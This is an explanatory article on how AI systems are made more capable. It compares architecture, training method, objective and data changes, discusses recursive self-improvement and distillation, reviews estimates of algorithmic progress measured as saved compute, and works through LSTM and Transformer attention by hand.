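# How AI systems are made more capable: architecture, training method, objective design and data augmentation compared

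## What an AI system is made of, and four ways to improve it

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns its behaviour from examples, whereas older methods relied on rules written by a programmer. Most AI systems now in wide use, including chatbots and image generators, are based on neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic containing many adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets those numbers. These systems have become more capable partly because developers used far more computing power and data, and partly because they changed how the systems are built and trained. Those changes fall into four kinds: a new architecture, a new training method, a new objective, and data augmentation, which creates extra training examples by transforming existing ones. The differences between the four are easiest to see in a complete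 system, even a very small one.

### One small model, from input to test

*microgpt* (2026), by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, is a complete language model in 200 lines of plain Python. A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and gives a probability to every possible next token, or unit of text. In a large commercial model, a token is a common word or a piece of a rarer one, from a vocabulary of about 100,000. Karpathy's model is trained on 32,033 first names, and its vocabulary has 27 tokens, which are the 26 letters and a marker that stands at both ends of every name.

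Take "emma". With a marker on each side it makes six tokens and so five predictions: the first letter, the three letters after it, and the fact that the name then stops. For each prediction the program looks up the current letter in a table, which gives a list of 16 numbers, and adds 16 more that stand for the letter's position. The list then passes through two blocks. The first, attention, compares the current position with all the earlier ones and mixes in information from those that match best. The second, a multilayer perceptron, works on the current position alone: it expands the list to 64 numbers, sets the negative ones to zero and shrinks the list to 16 again. A last multiplication gives 27 scores, one for each token, and a function called softmax turns the scores z into probabilities:

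p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The tables and multiplications contain 4,192 parameters, a little under half of them in the perceptron. The parameters start as small random numbers, so the first predictions are close to random guesses.

The loss is a number that measures how bad the model's guess is. Here it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over the name. A blind guess among 27 tokens has a loss of −log(1/27), about 3.3, and the loss would be 0 if the model gave every correct token a probability of 1. Backpropagation then uses the chain rule to compute the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. In Karpathy's toy example, L = ab + a, with a = 2 and b = 3. The gradient for a is b + 1 = 4, so raising a by 0.001 raises L by about 0.004, and the program lowers a to reduce L. In general, each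 parameter θ becomes θ − η · ∂L/∂θ, where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The script uses a refinement of this rule, an optimiser called Adam. It trains on one name per step, and over 1,000 steps, about a minute on a laptop, the loss falls from about 3.3 to about 2.37. The typical probability given to the correct token therefore rises from 1 in 27 to about 1 in 11. The model then produces names like "kamon" and "karai".

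Only unseen examples can show whether the model has learned regularities of names in general or only of the names it trained on. The printed loss comes close to such a test, because the script computes it for each name before making the update from that name. One name is a noisy sample, though, and the loss went up at the second step. A proper test would freeze the parameters and average the loss over some of the 31,000 names that the run never uses. If the loss is low on the training names and high on the others, the model has overfitted. The course page *Overfitting & Underfitting* says this usually comes from too little data, and contrasts it with underfitting, in which both losses are high. A thousand steps on a thousand different names leave much less room for overfitting than a thousand steps on the same twenty names would.

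### The same loop at full size

Developers train large models with this loop on a larger scale. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues documents and does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training is everything developers do to the model afterwards. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loop but replaces the documents with chosen conversations. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a person or a program scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring answers more probable.

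Compute is the number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, that a training run uses, although people often use the word for the chips too. One FLOP is an addition or multiplication of two numbers. As a rough rule, training takes six operations per parameter per token, two for the prediction and four for the gradient. By this rule, the names model takes on the order of 100 million operations to train, and a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens takes about 10²⁵.

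Researchers grade a model by its loss on unseen text or by its score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench, for example, uses real bug reports from software projects, and a model passes an item if its fix passes the project's own tests. A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that its scores no longer show which of two strong models is better. *When AI builds itself* (2026), an essay by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, notes that this often happens below 100% because some questions are ambiguous or have no solution.

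### Four questions

*Machine Learning Basics*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, builds a learning algorithm out of a model, an optimisation algorithm, a cost function and a dataset. Each ingredient answers a question, and each question marks out one route to a better system:

1. What functions can the model compute? (architecture)
2. How does training find the parameters? (training method)
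3. What counts as success? (objective)
4. Which examples does training use? (data augmentation, with data selection beside it)

A model's architecture determines which functions it can represent. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) treats a network with a fixed structure as a class of functions, where each setting of the parameters picks out one function. Without its attention block, the names model would predict the next letter from only the current letter and its position. The second letter is "u" in both "quinn" and "lucy", so the model would have to make the same prediction after "qu" as after "lu", however long it trained and on whatever names, unless its architecture changed.

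A new training method changes which function training finds and how much compute that takes, but not the set of functions the model can represent. Examples include switching between plain gradient descent and Adam, or changing the learning rate schedule. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022) makes the same distinction between objective and algorithm, counts the random starting values as part of the algorithm, and warns that a badly configured algorithm can make training fail altogether. Model size is harder to classify. The number of layers is part of the architecture, but once the amount of compute is fixed, choosing between a large model trained on few tokens and a smaller one trained on many is a decision about how to use that compute, so it belongs with the training method. Reinforcement learning also spans two categories, since its procedure is a training method and the reward it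 maximizes is an objective.

The objective an AI system is trained on is seldom what people want from it. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained speech recognisers to label short slices of sound, but users cared about whole words. Averaging the predictions of ten such models raised accuracy on the slices from 58.9% to 61.1%, but the word error rate fell only from 10.9% to 10.7%. They attributed this small improvement to the mismatch between the two measures. Researchers who work on objectives try to narrow gaps like this one, or to find a quantity that is easier to optimise.

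Data augmentation relies on knowing which changes to an example leave the correct answer the same. An image of a handwritten 3 is still a 3 when shifted by two pixels, so one labelled image can yield many. There is no equally convenient change for names, and reversing "emma" produces a bad example. The related practice of data selection means choosing which raw examples to keep and in what proportions.

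A model can also improve without any of these four methods. Karpathy lists three ways to get better results from a model that generates names: train it for longer, make it bigger, or use a larger dataset. More compute and more raw data help so reliably that, if they vary in a comparison, their effect will be mistaken for the new method's. For example, if a new architecture uses twice as much compute per token and the experimenter trains both models for the same number of steps, the new model gets twice the compute. A fair comparison either fixes the FLOP and the raw data and compares results, or fixes the result and measures how much compute the change saves. Augmentation adds no raw data, since it makes its extra examples from existing ones, but training on them still uses FLOP. Compute at the time of use also has to be accounted for, since many recent models do better by generating long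 chains of reasoning before they answer.

### Conventional and recursive improvement

Changing one of the four ingredients is a conventional improvement. In recursive self-improvement, by contrast, AI systems improve the means of building their successors, and those successors do the same in turn. Definitions of the term differ in how much they require. Anthropic reserves it for a system that can design and develop its successor fully autonomously, and stated in June 2026 that no such system yet existed. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) requires only that AI assist its own research and development, and that the resulting better systems assist that work further. Much current practice might qualify under that definition. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) comes closer to providing a test. It requires that a successor be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the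 same resources, and that such gains continue along a whole sequence of systems.

None of these definitions depends on who had the idea. Suppose a coding agent tries two hundred replacements for the step in the names model that sets negative numbers to zero, and one of them lowers the test loss. If an engineer set the goal, checks the result and decides whether to adopt it, this is an ordinary change of architecture, even though an agent found it. If the agent's own system runs the check, adopts the change and trains a successor that finds the next one more easily, the loop is closed. The replacement and the compute it saves are the same in both cases. AI systems already write most of the code at some laboratories, so the origin of an idea would be a poor basis for these definitions.

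Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sort methods by who or what validates a change: a person who reviews each one, an automatic signal whose results people audit, or the system alone. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their survey describe improvement against a fixed outside standard, mostly with people auditing the results. The exact shares deserve little weight because keyword rules did much of the sorting and one person made the corrections. The survey also covers only what laboratories choose to publish. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that more AI participation in research does not by itself show that a sustained recursive process is under way, and that changing one component may not improve a system's general research ability.

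Self-improvement can still be recursive when humans are involved. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the loop as an entire research organisation, including its people, and counts it as largely closed if the organisation efficiently evaluates AI contributions and builds them into the next system. On this view closure is a matter of degree, though the extreme case, where the system generates, checks and applies its own changes, is still easy to recognise.

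### Distillation, which fits two routes at once

Some methods belong to two of the four categories. The most important is distillation, which trains a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces the idea to work by Buciluă and colleagues in 2006; Hinton and colleagues gave it its usual form.

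An ordinary label for an image of a handwritten 2 is simply "2". A trained teacher gives more than that. It might assign this particular 2 a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, and do the reverse for a differently drawn 2. Those ratios carry information about which digits resemble which, but the numbers are so small that they hardly affect the loss. The remedy is to divide the scores by a temperature T before the softmax:

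p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

This takes the T-th root of each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. At T = 20, if 2, 3 and 7 were the only options, the probabilities in the example would become roughly 54%, 27% and 19%. The student trains to match these softened targets at the same temperature, then uses T = 1 after training. When the correct labels are available, Hinton and colleagues add a second loss term for them, usually with a much lower weight. They multiply the first term by T² because the gradients from softened targets scale as 1/T².

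On the standard set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's softened output probabilities. In another experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they raised its general bias towards answering "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. They tuned that bias on the test set, which inflates the figure, but the smaller network could only have learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network gave for images of other digits.

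Distillation can be described as a change of data, because the student trains on different targets, or as a change of objective, because it minimises a different loss. At temperature T = 1 the two descriptions are exactly equivalent. *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) points out that the combined loss then equals the ordinary loss on a blend of the true label and the teacher's probabilities, because the loss is linear in the target. No experiment could separate the two descriptions, so the choice is one of convenience. When a student trains with the usual next-token loss on text that a teacher wrote, it is natural to call the change one of data. When it matches the teacher's probabilities at a raised temperature, "objective" fits better.

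Distillation uses one model to help produce another, but it does not count as recursive because a person normally arranges it and the student is usually weaker than the teacher. Bengio and colleagues conclude that it can quickly spread the abilities of the most capable systems but cannot directly advance those systems, since it needs an existing teacher. Work from 2018, cited in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, is at least a partial exception, because a student with the same architecture as its teacher could end up better than the teacher.

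Distillation also makes it harder to compare methods at fixed compute and data. The large digit network had trained on images shifted by up to two pixels, and the student gained some of the benefit without training on any shifted images. The student's FLOP count also leaves out the teacher's compute. This omission is reasonable when a laboratory distils a flagship model that it had to build anyway, but if it trains the teacher only to produce the student, the teacher's compute should count toward the student's total.

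## Expressing an improvement as saved compute

Researchers can express an improvement as the FLOP it saves in reaching a fixed result. This puts very different changes, such as a new optimiser and a cleaner dataset, on a single scale, and the savings can be compared with the growth in computing power. Many published figures for the pace of AI progress are of this kind. They range from less than 2 times a year to about 60 times, and a good part of the spread comes from properties of the measure itself.

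### The compute-equivalent gain

Suppose an old system reaches some level of performance with compute C, and a new system reaches the same level with C/f(C). The factor f(C) is the new system's compute-equivalent gain. If f(C) is 4, the new system needs a quarter of the compute.

The effective compute of a training run is the amount of compute the old system would have needed to do as well. If an improvement saves the same factor f at every scale, a run that uses C compute has an effective compute of f × C. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) imagined researchers scaling up 2012 methods until they matched 2018 results, with more parameters, more data and some tuning, but "nothing more clever than that". They estimated that the effective compute of the largest experiments grew 7.5 million times between those years, multiplying the 300,000-fold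 growth in raw FLOP by 25 to account for better methods.

The gain is usually not the same at every scale. A language model's loss falls with compute roughly along a power law, towards a floor that no model can beat because text is partly unpredictable. The part of the loss above the floor is the excess loss. Take two invented systems with the same constant a:

old: excess loss = a · C^−0.08

new: excess loss = a · C^−0.10

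The new system matches the old one when its own compute C′ satisfies C′^−0.10 = C^−0.08, so C′ = C^0.8. Then

f(C) = C / C^0.8 = C^0.2

If the old system uses 10¹⁰ units of compute, f is 100 and the new system needs 10⁸. If the old system uses 10¹⁵ units, f is 1,000 and the new one needs 10¹². The measured gain is ten times larger in the second case only because the developers used more compute, so it is a scale-dependent gain. The gain shrinks at smaller scales. At one unit the two systems are equal, and below that the old one is better, so a researcher with a very small compute budget would reject the new system.

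When a gain depends on scale, its size also depends on which system's budget is held fixed. If the old system's budget is fixed at 10¹⁰ units, the gain is f(10¹⁰) = 100. If the new system's budget is fixed at 10¹⁰ units instead, it does as well as the old system does with 10^12.5, so its effective compute is about 316 times its actual compute.

If the new system had kept the old exponent and only lowered the constant a by 5.4%, it would have matched the old system's loss with half the compute at every scale. Small changes in loss correspond to large factors of compute because the curves are so flat. A 10% cut in excess loss is equivalent to 3.7 times the compute with an exponent of 0.08, and 8.2 times with an exponent of 0.05, so a modest error in the exponent can more than double the estimated gain.

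In 2022, DeepMind researchers published a better rule, named after their model Chinchilla, for dividing a compute budget between parameters and training tokens. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) calculates that the rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2 (2019) and by a factor of 4 at the scale of PaLM, a much larger model from 2022.

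The gain also depends on the reference algorithm. If the older system in the example had an exponent of 0.09, the gain at 10¹⁵ units would be about 32 instead of 1,000. The target matters too. Ho and colleagues estimated how quickly the compute needed to match each of three older language models fell. It halved every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, every 5.9 months for GPT-2 and every 6.9 months for Gopher.

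### Image recognition

Hernandez and Brown used the most direct method, retraining the systems. Their benchmark was ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and their reference was AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that set off the current wave of interest in the field. They trained well-known later classifiers, mostly from public code with its suggested settings, and counted the FLOP each one used before it matched AlexNet's accuracy. A model matched AlexNet when its five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of test images.

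By 2019, the network EfficientNet needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy. The requirement had halved about every 16 months, while Moore's law, the historical trend in chip efficiency, would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same period. EfficientNet made 22 times fewer passes through the training images and used half as much compute per pass. GoogLeNet made 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet, but each pass took about 2.6 times as much compute, so its total was only 4.3 times lower.

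Even in this clean design, small choices changed the result. AlexNet had come within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if training had stopped there, the factor would have been 30. The newer networks at first tended to reach the target on the 31st pass, when the training code suddenly cut the learning rate. Hernandez and Brown smoothed out that drop, which often raised the measured savings two- to fourfold but barely changed the final accuracy.

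Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used published results to collect the accuracy, training compute and number of training images of more than a hundred ImageNet classifiers. They fitted a formula in which accuracy depends on effective compute and effective data, both of which can grow with the calendar year. Better methods reduced the compute needed for a given accuracy much more than the data needed. The compute needed halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

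They gave two reasons why their rate is faster than the earlier one. AlexNet's accuracy is a low target, and retraining an old network with modern software gives it improvements the original lacked. They also showed that the rate depends heavily on the target. If the target is 60% accuracy on the first guess, the compute needed halves every 7.7 months, or falls about threefold a year. At 88% it halves every 0.67 months, which would be roughly 250,000-fold a year. Old networks can hardly reach 88%, so they would need enormous compute, and any newer network that gets there appears to save a huge amount. Hernandez and Brown had also checked a second target and found almost the same rate, a halving every 17 months, but networks from 2015 could easily reach both of their targets.

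### Language models

For text, the best-known estimate is the 2024 one by Ho and colleagues. They gathered published and new test results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all scored by how well they predicted the next token of Wikipedia articles or of the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. To these they fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss L from the number of parameters N and training tokens D, with an extra factor for the passage of time t:

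L = (A / N^α) · e^(−pt) + (B / D^β) · e^(−qt)

The first term is the error from having a finite model, and the second is the error from having finite data. A positive p means that each year's methods make a model behave as if it had more parameters, and a positive q means they make it behave as if it had been trained on more data. Since compute is about 6ND, the growth factor for effective compute is the product of the growth factors for effective parameters and effective data. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and kept one that predicted well for models left out of the fit.

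Their central estimate was that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They could not establish from the data whether the savings came in parameters or in tokens. Neither p nor q alone was distinguishable from zero, but low estimates of one went with high estimates of the other, so the total was better determined than its parts. They also estimated that the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, lowered the excess loss by only 4.6% compared with the recurrent networks and other designs before it. They converted this into a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7.

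Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods between 2014 and 2023 were worth about 22,000 times more compute. This is an extrapolation, and they pointed out that they did not observe a gain of even 10,000 times anywhere in their data. Compounding also magnifies the uncertainty. Over nine years, the two ends of their interval for the halving time give factors of about 190 and about 17 million. The same caution applies to their comparison with hardware, although its direction is more believable, because actual training compute grew about a millionfold over the period and so contributed more than better methods did.

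### Joined benchmarks and catching up

Loss on Wikipedia text is a poor guide to what a chatbot can do, and benchmarks for more useful abilities rarely last long enough to show a trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 38 benchmarks on one scale. It assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, chosen to fit 1,324 scores from 179 models. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50%. Overlapping sets of models link the benchmarks, so a model from 2023 can be compared with one from 2025 even if they never took the same test.

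To turn ability into compute, they assumed that

ability = k · ln(compute) + b

where b stands for the quality of the methods and data, and k is the exchange rate between compute and ability. They estimated k within families of models that share a recipe and differ in size, so that the differences reflect compute. Only three families had enough data, all from Meta's Llama series and with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

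That factor is based on twelve models. The first two Llama families imply yearly factors of 5 and 4, and the third implies 20, which the researchers could not explain. Including the uncertainty in each family, the range is 1 to 50. Other methods in the same paper gave about 3, 10 and 20. The researchers also assumed that the gain does not depend on scale, because they lacked the data to test this.

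*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, gives an even higher figure. It measures how fast later developers catch up, meaning how quickly the compute needed to reach a score falls once a model has reached it. For each score level, it fits a line through the models that set a new low in training compute. The scores come from an index that averages several benchmarks. For 2023 to 2025, the median line gives a 16-fold reduction per year, and a weighted average of the lines gives about 60-fold.

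An early critic objected that inefficient reference models inflate the result. Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, the critic argued, had used a great deal of compute to make up for weak methods, so almost any later model would look like a large advance. A rerun without the two models left the median at 16 and lowered the average from 57 to 44. The critic accepted that they were not the main cause, but still thought the method too sensitive to choices that should not matter. The general worry is justified. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach one of the score levels, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less compute. Claude's developers cannot have found all of that saving in a week. The gap appears so large partly because the data omits many commercial models whose compute outsiders do not know, some of which probably reached the level before Grok 3 and with less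 compute.

Even with perfect data, the speed of catching up would be a poor measure of effective compute at the frontier. A follower can train on text that the leading model wrote, or distil that model, and already knows that the result is possible, while the leader has none of these advantages. The catch-up rate is useful for estimating how soon a given ability will be cheap enough for many developers to copy, but it probably overstates the speedup that the leader gets from better methods.

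Converted to yearly factors, the central estimates are:

| Estimate | What it compares | Period | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Retrained image classifiers at AlexNet's accuracy | 2012–2019 | 1.7 times |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Published image classifiers | from 2012 | 2.5 times (1.4 to 8) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Next-token prediction | 2012–2023 | 2.7 times (1.8 to 6.3) |
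| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 38 joined benchmarks | 2023–2025 | 6 times (1 to 50) |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier scores | 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |

The figures grow over time, but this is weak evidence that progress sped up, because the first three leave out post-training and the last two include some of it. Ho and colleagues (2024) looked for a change of pace in their own data and found a marked one only when they split it at the start of 2017.

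### Doubts about the estimates

Except for the retraining of image classifiers, these estimates are all observational. Researchers inferred the effect of better methods from how results changed over time across models that other people had built for other reasons. Training compute grew over the same years, which makes it hard to separate its effect from that of better methods.

Parker Whitfill objected to the formulas behind the 2024 estimate, according to an essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field. The estimate treats the quality of methods as depending only on the date, as if every laboratory were equally good at any moment. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most compute, the formula attributes some of the methods' gains to compute, and the estimated rate of progress is too low. If the better laboratories use less compute,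 the estimated rate is too high. Whitfill argued that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than the estimate. The essay's author, who worked on that estimate, called the objection potentially devastating.

Data are scarcer than the number of models suggests, because a usable model needs a known release date, a score comparable with other models' scores and a figure for training compute, which developers often keep secret. A trend fitted to only a few such models can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar ability and about a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed kept falling fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. The agreement between estimates is also less reassuring than it looks, because MIRI's figure uses Epoch AI's numbers for training compute, and Epoch AI staff took part in three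 of the other four estimates.

Most compute figures also leave out post-training, and there is little public information about how much compute goes into fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. When a developer adds a long stage of reinforcement learning and scores rise, the improvement appears to have needed no extra compute if only pretraining is counted. That error was small while post-training used a few per cent of the total, but it grows as developers devote more compute to it.

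Scores can also rise because developers train for the tests. To check for this, Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated abilities separately from benchmarks that AI companies report and from benchmarks that none of them report. The first estimates were higher by 0.12 units, which is equivalent to two or three months of progress and could easily be due to chance. The check would miss a narrower problem, in which models improve more at tasks that resemble benchmarks than at work nobody has turned into a benchmark.

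An Epoch AI essay gives a personal best guess that software progress, meaning better algorithms and better data together, cuts the training compute needed for a given ability about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor lies between 2 and 50. The guess is informal and might change from one day to the next. One check is to compare GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 model that used about the same training compute. The newer model does much better on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, which implies that the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 5 each year.

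At the tenfold yearly rate discussed in the essay, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier and has a broadly similar architecture. In the essay's account, part of that gain comes from data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered, purpose-made and often synthetic text, and distillation can save a great deal of compute. DistilBERT, a small language model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. That comparison leaves out the compute spent on the teacher, as do most efficiency estimates for models trained on synthetic text.

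The rest of the answer is scale dependence. If a few inventions become more valuable as compute grows, a steady rise in compute will look like a steady stream of inventions. The essay treats both explanations as important but incomplete. It cites a year in which models improved although training compute grew little, which better data probably explains more easily than scale dependence does.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares four estimates of the yearly efficiency gain. Three imply factors between 2.5 and 3.2. The fourth is about 1.1, because it counts only the part of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale when they retrained older systems. The distinction between scale-dependent and scale-independent gains matters little to a developer whose compute is growing quickly, since that developer gets the full gain.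 With fixed compute, only the smaller gain would remain, unless new inventions replaced the contribution of scale.

### Improvements that saved compute does not measure

The compute-equivalent gain assumes that the old system could have reached the same result with enough compute, which is not always true. Without attention, the names model cannot tell "qu" from "lu" however much compute it uses, so the gain from adding attention is infinite for any result that depends on the difference. In less extreme cases the gain is finite but nobody can measure it. Hernandez and Brown guessed that scaling up an early game-playing method, without new ideas, to the level of AlphaGo, the first program to beat top professionals at Go, could easily have taken 1,000 times the compute, but nobody has done that run. Their figure of 44 also leaves out AlexNet's own contribution, because it starts from AlexNet,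 whose results no earlier system had matched. They concluded that new abilities probably account for more of the field's progress than the savings they could observe.

Improvements in training stability are hard to express as saved compute for a similar reason. When Hernandez and Brown tried to train ShuffleNet, one of the newer image networks, without batch normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers passing through the network, it failed to learn at all. They suspected that carefully chosen starting values would have fixed this. The main benefit of batch normalisation may therefore be that it prevents failed runs and weeks of tuning, but their measure counts only the FLOP of the successful run.

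Long context lets a model use a large amount of earlier text at once, such as a whole book or a body of code. It lowers average loss only a little, because most next tokens depend on nearby words. In a rough calculation, Ho and colleagues (2024) found that the yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts was 10% to 60% as large as the reduction from all the progress in methods they measured. The benefit is far greater for a user whose question depends on page 3 of a 300-page contract.

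FLOP are also an imperfect measure of cost. Between 2015 and 2019, the compute needed to match the image network ResNet-50 fell tenfold. Over roughly a year, entrants in a public contest cut the price of training to the same accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60, a 184-fold reduction. Cheaper chips and cloud services helped, as did programs that kept the chips busy more of the time. A method that uses the same number of FLOP but spreads them better across thousands of chips has a compute-equivalent gain of 1, but it can still be a major advance.

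The compute needed to run a model is separate from the compute needed to train it. In image recognition, the two fell at about the same pace. Five years after AlexNet, ShuffleNet matched its accuracy with 18 times fewer FLOP per image. For language models, Tadepalli uses an estimate that the running compute needed for a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Training and running compute can also move in opposite directions. A model that writes long chains of reasoning before it answers may match one trained with ten times as much compute. The gain in training compute is then 10, even if each answer takes twenty times as much compute to produce.

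## Architecture: from recurrent networks to the Transformer

In 2017, researchers at Google replaced recurrent networks with a design they called the Transformer, the best-known change of architecture in language modelling. In later experiments on very small models, the Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than an older recurrent network. Extrapolating to the compute that a typical notable model used in 2023 gave a difference of several hundred times. Both architectures can predict the next token, but they differ in how information from an early token reaches a late prediction.

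### Recurrent networks and the LSTM

A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, as a running summary. At step t it computes a new state from the current token x_t and the previous state:

h_t = f(x_t, h_{t−1})

The network uses the same parameters at every step, so it can read a text of any length. But it is hard to train, because the gradient that links a late prediction to an early token is a product with one factor for each step in between. If every factor is 0.9, a hundred steps shrink the gradient to about 0.00003 of its size, and the network learns almost nothing from the early token.

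Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, reduced this problem with a network, the LSTM, that has a second store called the cell state and changes it mainly by addition. In the account of Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues (2024), in *xLSTM*, each cell follows two rules:

new cell value = forget gate × old cell value + input gate × new content

hidden state = output gate × tanh(new cell value)

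The three gates are numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the current token and the previous hidden state. Suppose one cell records whether the subject of a sentence is plural. In "the keys to the old cabinet are", the input gate opens at "keys" and the cell takes the value 1. If the forget gate then stays at 0.98 and the input gate near 0, the cell still holds 0.92 after "cabinet", and the network can use this value to give "are" a higher probability than "is". The gradient along this path also shrinks by only 2% a step, so the network can learn the agreement rule. Over 200 steps, however, a forget gate of 0.98 leaves less than 2% of the original value.

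A recurrent network's state has the same size after ten tokens as after ten thousand, so a long text has to fit into the same space as a short one. This badly hurt the first neural translation systems, in which one recurrent network compressed the whole source sentence into a single list of numbers and a second network wrote the translation from that list. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, gave such a system an English sentence about a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker". The French output was correct up to the words for "medical centre", but then said that the right depended on someone's state of health.

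Their remedy was to keep one state for every source word. Before writing each French word, the system scored all those states for relevance, turned the scores into weights with a softmax, and took the weighted average, a procedure called attention. With both systems trained on sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the score on English-to-French translation from 17.8 to 26.8 BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how closely a translation's wording overlaps with a human one. A version with attention trained only on sentences of up to 30 words still scored 21.5.

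*Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) measured how much earlier text an LSTM language model uses by cutting the text off at different distances. Text beyond the most recent 150 to 250 tokens, depending on the dataset, changed the model's perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by only about 1%. Changing the model's size did not alter that distance.

Recurrent networks must also process text in order. Step 1,000 depends on the state from step 999, so a chip with thousands of arithmetic units cannot compute the steps of one text in parallel. Even with unlimited data and a perfect memory, an LSTM would make poor use of the hardware used to train language models.

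### Attention, worked by hand

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed recurrence and let attention do all the work of moving information between tokens. In each attention layer, the Transformer multiplies every token's list of numbers by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. A token's query is compared with the keys of other tokens to find which of them matter to it, and the values carry the content that it then receives. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

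Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

where d_k is the length of a key. Take the start of "quinn" in Karpathy's names model, which is the opening marker, "q" and "u", and let the lists be two numbers long, with invented values:

| Token | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| marker | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| q | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | (4, 0) |
| u | (0, 2) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |

To predict the letter after "u", the model takes the dot product of the query (0, 2) with each key. That means multiplying entry by entry and adding, and it gives 0 for the marker, 4 for "q" and 2 for "u" itself. Division by √2 turns these into 0, 2.83 and 1.41. Their exponentials are 1, 16.92 and 4.11, which sum to 22.03, so the weights are 0.045, 0.768 and 0.187. The output is the weighted sum of the values:

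0.045 · (1, 1) + 0.768 · (4, 0) + 0.187 · (0, 2) = (3.12, 0.42)

A language model must not use later tokens, so the program sets their scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. The marker therefore gives all its weight to itself, and its output is its own value, (1, 1). For "q", the score is 1 against the marker and 2 against itself, the weights are 0.33 and 0.67, and the output is (3.01, 0.33).

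If "l" replaces "q", with the key (1, 0) and the value (0, 4), the weights for "u" become 0.164, 0.164 and 0.673, and its output changes to (0.16, 2.16). Because the output for "u" differs between "qu" and "lu", the later layers can predict different letters.

Dividing by √d_k keeps training stable. If the entries of a query and a key behave like independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k. With d_k = 64, scores typically have a magnitude of around 8, and a softmax over such scores gives nearly all the weight to one token and leaves a gradient close to zero. Dividing by 8 reduces the typical magnitude to about 1.

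### The rest of the Transformer

One attention operation gives each token a single weighted average. The 2017 model ran eight of these operations, called heads, in parallel. Each head had its own matrices and worked with lists of 64 numbers, and the model joined the results into one list of 512. One head can link a verb to its distant object while another links a pronoun to its noun. Because each head is small, the eight together need about as much computation as one full-sized head. In an ablation on English-to-German translation, the model scored 24.9 BLEU with one head, 25.8 with eight and 25.4 with thirty-two.

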